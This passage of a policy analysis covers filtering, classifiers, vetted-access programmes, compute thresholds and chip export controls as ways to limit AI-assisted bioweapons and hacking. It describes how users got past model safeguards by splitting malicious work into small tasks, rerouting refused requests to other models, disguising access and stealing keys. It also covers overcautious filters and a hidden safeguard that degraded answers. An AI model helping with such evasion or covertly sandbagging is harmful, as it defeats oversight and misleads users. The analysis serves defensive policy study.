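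Filtering training data should work much better for biology than for hacking if facts about pathogens come from relatively few documents while hacking draws on ordinary programming skill. Deleting every text about computer security would remove the names of known attacks and some standard techniques, but a model that can find and fix ordinary bugs could still look for security flaws.

Little direct evidence supports this difference. RMU brought the WMDP cybersecurity score close to chance, but this doesn't show that it removed the ability to hack, because the questions test what a model knows about attacks, and a model can fail them and still be able to carry one out. The larger loss on ordinary computer security questions also suggests that RMU removed defensive knowledge. None of the filtering experiments described here tested hacking, and outsiders cannot judge how well Anthropic's attempt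 to limit hacking in Claude Opus 4.7 worked.

The contrast with biology may also shrink as models improve. Diagnosing a failed experiment takes reasoning as well as facts, and a model that reasons well may be able to do it with only a textbook and a few papers. Filtering would then still remove the rarest knowledge but do less to limit what the model could help someone do.

### What small models cannot show

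The largest model in the filtering experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, and the others had 1.8 billion or fewer. O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their models with about 3 × 10²² arithmetic operations, less than a thousandth of the number used in the largest commercial training runs. They also stopped once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the public biology test, so the filter never had to remove expert knowledge. The medical experiments used a harmless subject partly because models that small are too weak to show dangerous abilities.

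Within this range, removal seems to work better in larger models. Token filtering and suppression became more effective as models grew, and in Shilov and colleagues' experiments less of the unwanted topic leaked into the rest of the model as size increased from 8 million to 64 million parameters. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that a filter missed, or from a handful in a prompt. They also found that larger models needed less retraining, relative to their original training, to recover what they had lost.

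Several leading developers have said that they filter their training data, but in 2025 O'Brien and colleagues found none that had explained precisely what it removed or how well this worked. A proper test would require training a very large model twice, with and without the dangerous material, which few organisations can afford. A developer could more cheaply publish its filtered model's scores before and after determined attempts to retrain it, and its scores on related subjects that legitimate scientists need.

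## What deployed AI systems show: filters, vetted users and restricted models

Some developers filter their training data, but the most capable AI models on sale can still attack computer networks and help with advanced biology. Their developers therefore try to control how people use them. Classifiers check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Developers also monitor accounts for suspicious patterns across many requests, and they limit some capabilities to vetted users, whose identity and purpose they have checked. A developer can even release one model under two names, with strict safeguards for the public and looser ones for approved users.

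### Filters and their mistakes

Harmful requests are so rare that even an accurate classifier can raise mostly false alarms. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, it set the classifiers to err on the side of caution. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions and sometimes caught harmless requests, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. This figure includes correct alarms and counts sessions instead of requests, so it is not a false-alarm rate. It also averages over all users, and a virologist probably sees far more alarms than a novelist.

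A flagged request usually goes to a weaker model. In Fable 5.2, the version current in November 2026, flagged cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests go to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Opus 4.8 is a sensible choice for cybersecurity, since it wrote far fewer working attacks than Opus 5 in Anthropic's tests. The drop in capability looks smaller for biology, because Opus 5 matched the stronger Mythos 5 on automated biology tests, although Opus 5 has its own classifiers.

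Fable 5.2 and the restricted Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, so comparing their scores gives some idea of how much the safeguards limit lawful users. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on a test of scientific research tasks, so the average loss across science is small. But it gives only the Mythos scores for cybersecurity and protein design, where lawful users of Fable probably lose most.

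Anthropic has loosened the filters since the launch. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a change in August 2026 reduced the number of biology requests that Fable passed to a weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests. The change mainly helped people with everyday questions, such as what a laboratory result means. The reduction alone does not show whether the filter has become more accurate or just more lenient, because that also depends on how many dangerous requests now get through.

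Anthropic reported 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity for Fable 5.1, released in September. The company's *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes this partly to a rule change that lets anyone use the model to find software flaws but not to write exploits, the programs that take advantage of them. Some of the improvement therefore came from allowing more uses, not from applying the rule more accurately.

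Fable 5 originally had a hidden safeguard that limited help with developing advanced AI models. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After complaints, the company made the safeguard visible and apologised, telling Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff". It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Lawful users who can see a block can object or go elsewhere, but if it is hidden they may trust a deliberately poor answer. However, a visible block also helps evaders work out which requests to reword.

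Specialists have mixed feelings about the filters. James Diggans, who oversees policy and biosecurity at the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience, finds it frustrating that chatbots refuse questions about which mutations help the COVID-19 virus spread, but he thinks refusing is right, according to the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg's summary of a TIME article. Mark Lambert of the security company ArmorCode complained to SecurityBrief that defenders had to work with limited tools while attackers used powerful AI without waiting for permission. His company had just gained access to a less restricted version of Claude, so he also had a commercial reason to praise the arrangement.

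### Judging the request instead of the topic

Many refusal rules ban broad topics or depend on what users say they intend. Rules that depend on stated intent mostly catch attackers who admit what they are doing. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models two requests for identical actions with different introductions. All three refused one request and complied with the other.

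Linder and colleagues propose ignoring stated intent and rating the technical content of a request on five scales:

- how much of an attack the answer would complete
- how much harm that attack could do
- how much expertise the answer would supply
- how much it would help a defender
- how often legitimate users ask for such things

A model that checks a program for security flaws contributes little to an attack. It contributes much more if it writes exploits for those flaws, and it completes most of the attack if it finds targets and runs the exploits. Fable 5.1's rule allows the first use but not the other two.

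The framework still requires judgement, because its ratings come from experts' opinions and each company has to decide which combinations to refuse. Defenders also have to write exploits, so a rule based on content still blocks some of their work.

An attacker can also divide a harmful project into requests that each look harmless. Linder and colleagues accept that no rule for single requests can deal with this. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Iranian user who was building spyware and fake login pages aimed at people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently once the user split the work into smaller tasks.

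### Vetted users

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing. The roughly 50 initial partners, including Apple, Cisco and CrowdStrike, looked for flaws in important software. By late May, they and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). This is good evidence that restricted access preserved a large benefit. The count does not show how much safer the software became, because people now find flaws faster than they can check and repair them.

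In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing. They are in more than 15 countries, and many work in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others depend on, and each had to meet its security requirements. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) predicts that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need such tools, far more than the roughly 200 organisations in the project.

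In the same announcement, dated 2 June, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release. A week later, it released Fable 5 to the public. The cautious settings may explain the apparent contradiction, since an imprecise filter can still be strong if its maker accepts many false alarms. Approved organisations received Mythos 5, the same model with some of the safeguards lifted.

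Anthropic also runs a Cyber Verification Program, which originally gave approved security professionals a single level of access to its less powerful models. On 6 October 2026, Anthropic replaced that single level with three tiers that include Mythos models, according to its *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
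| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests and writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but longer at present |
| Specialized | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

An individual must prove their identity with a government document and sometimes a live photograph. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work for clients. In-house and government teams must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The American rule on intrusion software relies on similar permission. No tier permits extortion, election interference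 or physical damage.

The program also tries to stop other people from using an approved applicant's access. Applicants must replace their access keys at least every seven days, and the rules for the lowest tier will tighten further on 15 December 2026. Anthropic's misuse report illustrates the risk with a case in which criminals stole one organisation's key and used it for about three weeks to attack others. A company that wants to offer the technology to its own customers needs separate approval, and those customers cannot yet give instructions to the model directly.

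By November the program covered Mythos 5.2, and a similar one for life scientists was open to applications. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at a science event in June that such schemes could build on drug companies' existing procedures for dangerous materials, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*. Google DeepMind also vets users for some advanced capabilities.

OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biotechnology and the life sciences, on 16 April 2026. Vesti.bg reports that OpenAI offered it only to qualified customers with strict internal controls. OpenAI also released GPT-5.4-Cyber to a restricted group in April. In June it was giving unrestricted cyber access only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The public version of its later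 GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cyber requests.

Schemes that vet users resemble Server-Gated Cryptography, but a court could order an approved bank to hand over its records, whereas an AI company has to judge for itself what an approved user is doing. Vetting also fails if outsiders get in, and Vesti.bg mentions reports that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos within weeks of its launch.

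### Five biological cases

Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report describes five research projects that used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons. The company withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and it does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

| Research | Possible benefit | What raised concern | Effect of the classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Vaccines and treatments | A military institute; disguised access | Blocked the grant application, but not later editing |
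| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Recognising dangerous natural strains | Pandemic potential; a disguised identity | The researcher used only the weakest models |
| How poxviruses disable immune defences | Weakening viruses | Live viruses at a state-associated laboratory; disguised access | None |
| Cataloguing and redesigning venom molecules | Painkillers and antidepressants | Some paralysing molecules; a state-supported programme | Very little |
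| Redesigning toxins | Mostly medical | A national programme; deliberately vague reports | Very little |

Every project had a plausible medical purpose, so Anthropic could not tell from the requests alone whether a project was dangerous. The company's suspicions depended largely on who was asking and how they had obtained access. These clues are inconclusive, because armies also develop vaccines, scientists often keep unpublished work vague so that rivals can't copy it, and people in countries that Anthropic does not serve must disguise their location to use Claude at all. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

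Anthropic banned the accounts in the last two cases for breaking its regional rules. A user's location is much easier to establish than their purpose, but it is a poor sign of harm, because the ban would also apply to a doctor in the same country.

Even an honest scientist may not know what their work is for. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive research. A company that checked only the researchers' intentions would have approved them, so companies also need to check the institution. The FBI's conclusion that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the 2001 anthrax letters suggests that institutional checks have limits too.

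The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, all on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic says its classifiers kept the researcher off the stronger models and that the help was mainly clerical. This is encouraging if correct, because a filter can then reduce the help someone gets even when it does not stop them. But the case study mentions no blocked attempts on a stronger model, so cost or habit might also explain the choice. Anthropic's estimate of the help also includes study design, which is more than clerical work. As companies retire old models, the weakest one on sale will become more capable, so restricting someone to it will protect less.

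In the chikungunya case, the classifier blocked the grant application, but the scientists were customers of a platform that rerouted requests to a competitor's model when Claude refused them. The platform served dozens of life scientists, and its developer had arranged the rerouting. Anthropic banned the accounts and helped to take down the network, but the operator regained access within days. A filter at one company offers limited protection if another company's model will answer the same question.

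In the poxvirus case, a reseller's customer used Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The classifier allowed it because the research aimed to weaken the virus, although knowing which genes disable immunity could also help someone strengthen a virus. The two toxin projects proceeded because Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices from making known weapons, not to judge experts working on new molecules. Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot both permit the benefit and prevent the harm in such work, and that advanced biological capabilities can be offered safely only through programmes for trusted users.

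The conclusion is reasonable, but Anthropic sells the access it recommends, and outsiders cannot check the cases without names or records. The National (2026) quotes a social media user who complained that the company's claims "cannot be verified". Anthropic also chose notable cases instead of typical ones, so they do not show how common such research is. The report is still more credible than a list of successes would be, because it includes facts that reflect badly on Anthropic, such as the operator's quick return.

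Nobody can observe an attack that a safeguard prevented. Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos models apart from one case of unauthorised copying. This could be because the safeguards are strong, because the models have been on the market only a short time, or because the company failed to notice some misuse.

### Who decides, and who is left out

Supporters of vetted access say it gives capable tools to the people who need them without waiting for filters to become precise. An OpenAI spokesperson argued that cyber capabilities will spread anyway and that defenders need better tools early. The delay before attackers get similar models should benefit defenders directly, provided they use it to fix the flaws they find, whereas the delay from encryption controls benefited intelligence agencies.

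Vesti.bg reports two objections to letting private companies decide whom to trust. Connor Leahy, who directs the US work of the campaign group ControlAI, compares it to letting companies choose how much pollution to put in drinking water. Steph Batalis of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, points out that it is harder to define a legitimate researcher outside American institutions, so foreign scientists may lose out.

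The US government has had some role in these decisions. It used export controls to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after their launch, then allowed Anthropic to restore it. It also helps review every application for the Specialized tier. But according to IDM, a presidential order on AI stated that it created no mandatory licensing or approval process for models, so companies still make most decisions about ordinary applicants. Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw access at its sole discretion.

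More government involvement would not necessarily help foreign scientists. Responding to the five cases, Andrew Weber, a former senior US defence official, told The New York Times that Russia, China and North Korea were still developing banned biological weapons and that it was "imperative" to deny their researchers these models (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, 2026). Such a rule would also exclude scientists in those countries who study natural outbreaks and produce information that can protect people elsewhere.

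### Open models and copied models

Vetted access protects against misuse only while similar models are unavailable elsewhere. Open-weight models have historically been three to seven months behind the leading closed ones, according to Epoch AI figures reported by Vesti.bg. If that gap holds, counting from April 2026, open models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-Rosalind between July and November 2026. They may take longer to catch up in hacking, where Epoch AI found Mythos Preview well ahead of the previous trend. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards against misuse.

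Restricting access could also slow the competitors, because some open-weight developers train on answers from leading closed models, a practice called distillation. Anthropic accuses the Chinese company Alibaba of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026. Most of the copying that Anthropic describes targeted models available to the general public, so restricting only the strongest models did not prevent it.

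Filters on dangerous subjects may not prevent it either. Anthropic says its own research shows that a copied model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the collected answers contain little about those subjects. The original model's safeguards do not carry over to the copy. The finding fits the hypothesis that dangerous skills depend partly on general ability, but it is unreplicated, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping its competitors.

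### Detection as well as denial

A determined user who cannot get help from one company may find it elsewhere, so someone also has to notice the attempt. In August, RAND (2026) proposed a layered strategy of nine measures against AI-assisted biological attacks. Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, and a fourth expands the screening of orders and customers for biological materials. Three more aim to deter attackers through early warning, tracing the source of an attack and responding quickly to outbreaks. The last two would monitor the use of AI models in real time and share warning signs between companies, agencies and governments.

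The best mix of measures depends on the attacker. RAND expects that losing access to materials and information may stop a lone attacker with few resources. A state or a well-funded group can get round such barriers, so RAND puts more weight on making attacks require more resources and increasing the chance of being caught. Events that look harmless separately can be a warning when seen together. In the chikungunya case, for example, Anthropic could see the requests that Claude refused, but only the competitor could see what its own model answered.

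Nobody has tested RAND's strategy as a whole. Some measures would take years to build, and RAND warns that several would lose effectiveness if the United States acted alone. The strategy would also affect useful research. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) notes that RAND wants to protect the same biological tools and datasets that are contributing to medical advances.

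Monitoring also requires records of what users ask, and many lawful companies do not want an AI developer to keep their confidential work. Some have agreements under which Anthropic stores nothing, and the chikungunya platform used such a service to hide its customers' requests. Anthropic now keeps data from Fable and Mythos models for 30 days by default, with exceptions for some customers. It plans to let companies store the records on systems they control, with automated checks for misuse, but this option was not yet generally available in November 2026.

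## Computing power and chip performance as substitutes for a capability line

A law on dangerous AI capabilities has to specify which models it covers, but nobody can test a model's capabilities before it exists. The computation used in training is much easier to measure. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), and a developer can estimate the total in advance. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 10,000 of these chips about a year.

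A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. Heim and Koessler point out that cloud companies can check how much computation a developer uses without learning its secrets, and that a developer who cuts computation to escape the rule will usually get a weaker model. Costs also rise with computation, so a threshold spares small companies. The main drawback is that computation is a poor indicator of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls capability an imperfect indicator of risk and computation an even less direct one.

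A compute threshold distinguishes developers by size. It does not separate harmful uses from beneficial ones, because the number of operations does not indicate whether people will use a model to design medicines or to attack networks, and a large general model may be able to do both.

### The thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act classifies general-purpose models with high-impact capabilities as posing "systemic risk", and it presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The Commission can also designate a model below that level. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that a developer must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold but can argue that the model is an exception. That argument must rest on the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines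 on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) from Technology's Legal Edge.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Their heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines the harm legislators feared as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from expert-level help with weapons, crimes that a model commits without human oversight, or loss of control. The law requires developers to assess these risks, but it uses computation to decide which developers it covers.

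| Law | Threshold | What it triggers | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notification, model evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | Threshold under review but unchanged in the July text |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Transparency reports; incident reports within 15 days; large developers also publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | First review of definitions due by January 2027 |
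| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Similar duties, but incident reports within 72 hours; large developers file a disclosure statement | Amended in March; takes effect in January 2027 |

None of these laws prohibits a model because of its size. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* comes closest. It bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but the statement mainly covers ownership and contact details. California's law does not require independent audits. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators removed an audit requirement due to start in 2030, along with duties for models below the compute threshold, to address opponents' concerns.

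New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment defined large developers by their revenue instead of their spending on computation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

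The original act also covered some smaller models distilled from frontier models, as A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes. The amended definition omits them. Distillation can transfer much of a model's ability with a small fraction of the computation. For example, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that DistilBERT, an early language model, kept 97% of its teacher model's capabilities with about 3% of the computation. A distilled copy of a dangerous model could therefore fall far below 10²⁶ FLOP.

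France and Germany have pressed for a higher threshold for "systemic" AI models to reduce the burden on local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that the Commission's priorities for the year include a review of the threshold. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. The amendments to the AI Act that took effect on 27 July left the duties on general-purpose models in place, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

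### How a fixed threshold drifts

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. If the requirement falls by a factor *g* each year, a capability that takes *C* FLOP today will take *C*/*g*ᵗ after *t* years. At a threefold annual improvement, what takes 10²⁶ FLOP now will take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years, which is below even the EU's threshold. At a sixfold annual improvement, it will take about 4.6 × 10²³.

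Estimates of the annual factor vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two to six. Epoch AI's best guess is ten, with an 80% chance that the figure is between two and 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, measures how quickly models trained with less computing power match earlier ones. The table applies the formula to these estimates.

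| Annual improvement | Source of the figure | FLOP needed after three years for what takes 10²⁶ now | Time for the requirement to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 40 months |
| 6× | High end of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* range | 4.6 × 10²³ | 15 months |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | 10²³ | 12 months |
| 60× | MIRI's estimate | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 7 months |

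In the last row, a single A100 could do the work in under three weeks. The evidence is too weak to settle on a much narrower range, though few people would plan on the basis of that row. Developers often keep their training computation secret, and models soon reach the maximum score on the tests used to compare them. Measuring how much capability rises each year for a fixed amount of computation does not help much either, since the estimates in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units on the paper's scale.

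The gains may also be smaller for developers with little computation. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that save more computation at larger scales. In one comparison, a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this pattern holds, small developers might need longer to become able to train a dangerous model than the average rates suggest. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, far below the legal thresholds, and Epoch AI thinks better training data also explains much of the progress.

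Past rates of efficiency progress may be a poor guide if AI systems take over more of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) modelled AI research with a fixed supply of chips and human researchers. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations. That figure depended more on the rate of efficiency progress than on any other input, so it mostly reflects uncertainty about that rate.

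The computation used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, which would be 125-fold over three years. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are no longer at the frontier, while increasingly capable small models fall below it. Heim and Koessler see the growing number of covered models and the cost of overseeing them as reasons to raise the threshold, and efficiency gains as a reason to lower it. Faster computers made the encryption key-length limits of the 1990s outdated in a similar way.

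Training thresholds also don't count the computation used to run a model. Daley notes that letting a reasoning model work longer on a problem can add new capabilities without another training run. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) suggests that dangerous amounts of such computation may be feasible only on large clusters, which a government could monitor. But ordinary use is much harder to monitor, because a model that needed 10,000 to 100,000 chips for training can run on a few.

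### The export limits on chips

The United States has used a similar measure to restrict which chips China can buy. Its October 2022 rules gave each chip a performance score, roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scored 4,992, just above the limit of 4,800. The limit applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia therefore sold China the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second.

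In October 2023 the government removed the condition about data exchange and added limits for weaker chips, one of which began at a score of 2,400. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored 2,368. Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, describes it as specially designed to meet the export limits. The rule still had some effect, because the H20 calculated much more slowly than the restricted chips. But the score did not measure the H20's fast memory, which matters a great deal for running a trained model.

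The Trump administration halted H20 sales to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later. In December it agreed to allow sales of the H200, which scores about 15,800, more than three times the 2022 limit. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that since January 2026 officials have reviewed applications for such chips case by case instead of refusing them by default. Shipments to China cannot exceed half the quantity sold for use in the United States. Buyers must follow screening procedures, and an independent laboratory must test the chips.

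This licensing system relies more on quantities and users than on performance, but officials have struggled to judge the users. They had approved nearly 880,000 chips, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*, and a congressional committee found that over 30% were for organisations on a Pentagon list of companies linked to China's military. Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* reports that Tencent received approval for 150,000 chips although it had been on the list since January 2025. These approvals do not prove military use, because a listed company may want chips for civilian services. In a more basic failure, officials approved a buyer at whose address reporters found no sign of activity, according to Cybernews' *An empty building in China just got approved to buy Nvidia chips*.

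A licence does not guarantee delivery either. China restricts imports of the H200 to encourage the use of domestic chips, and about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. On 17 November 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips of that generation to China, without publicly explaining why. The same week, the Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from accessing AI chips overseas.

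### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds only as a way to decide which models regulators should examine. Capability tests would then determine which safeguards a model needs, and regulators could lift any precaution that proved unnecessary. A crude threshold is easier to justify under this approach because the developer of a harmless large model only has to pay for tests and paperwork and can still sell the model.

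The second stage cannot catch dangerous models that the filter misses, because it examines only the models that the filter selects. Specialised biological models are the clearest example. California's law covers only models trained on broad data and designed for general use, so it excludes narrow models of any size. The genome model Evo 2 took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about a fifth of the EU's threshold. A 2023 US executive order set a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's legislators acknowledged part of the problem in their act, which states that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that further legislation may then be necessary.

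The defence also assumes that governments will update the numbers. A recital of the AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes the EU threshold as "initial" and says it should be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, yet the figure dates from 2023. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year but can only recommend changes. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP at one review will take 10²⁶ by the next.

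### What a monitor could learn about a training run

Barnett proposes a much stricter use of thresholds, in which states would prohibit training above a set amount of computation and move large groups of chips into monitored data centres. Misclassifying a useful model would then block it entirely, so what monitors could find out would matter more.

A monitor who knows how many chips a site has and how long they ran can calculate the maximum computation they could have performed. For example, 10,000 A100s cannot reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a month. Records of network traffic may also help distinguish training from ordinary use, because chips training the same model constantly exchange updates. The monitor would have to combine records from several sites to detect a run divided between them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that monitors would also have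 to watch smaller clusters as efficiency improves.

None of these measurements shows what a run is for. Access to the training data would help mainly with specialised models because, as Hickey noted, the broad data used to train general models reveal little about their purpose. Even the developer may not yet know who will use the model. Barnett would allow some runs in narrow, safe fields, but monitors would then have to confirm that the chips were doing only the approved work. That would require more access to the developer's secrets, which Daley describes as the main obstacle to agreement.

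Monitors would also have to detect a prohibited run while training was under way. Daley warns that detecting it after someone has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". Barnett says the leading open models take up only about a terabyte, and thinks it could be impossible to prove to other states that every copy of a dangerous model is gone.
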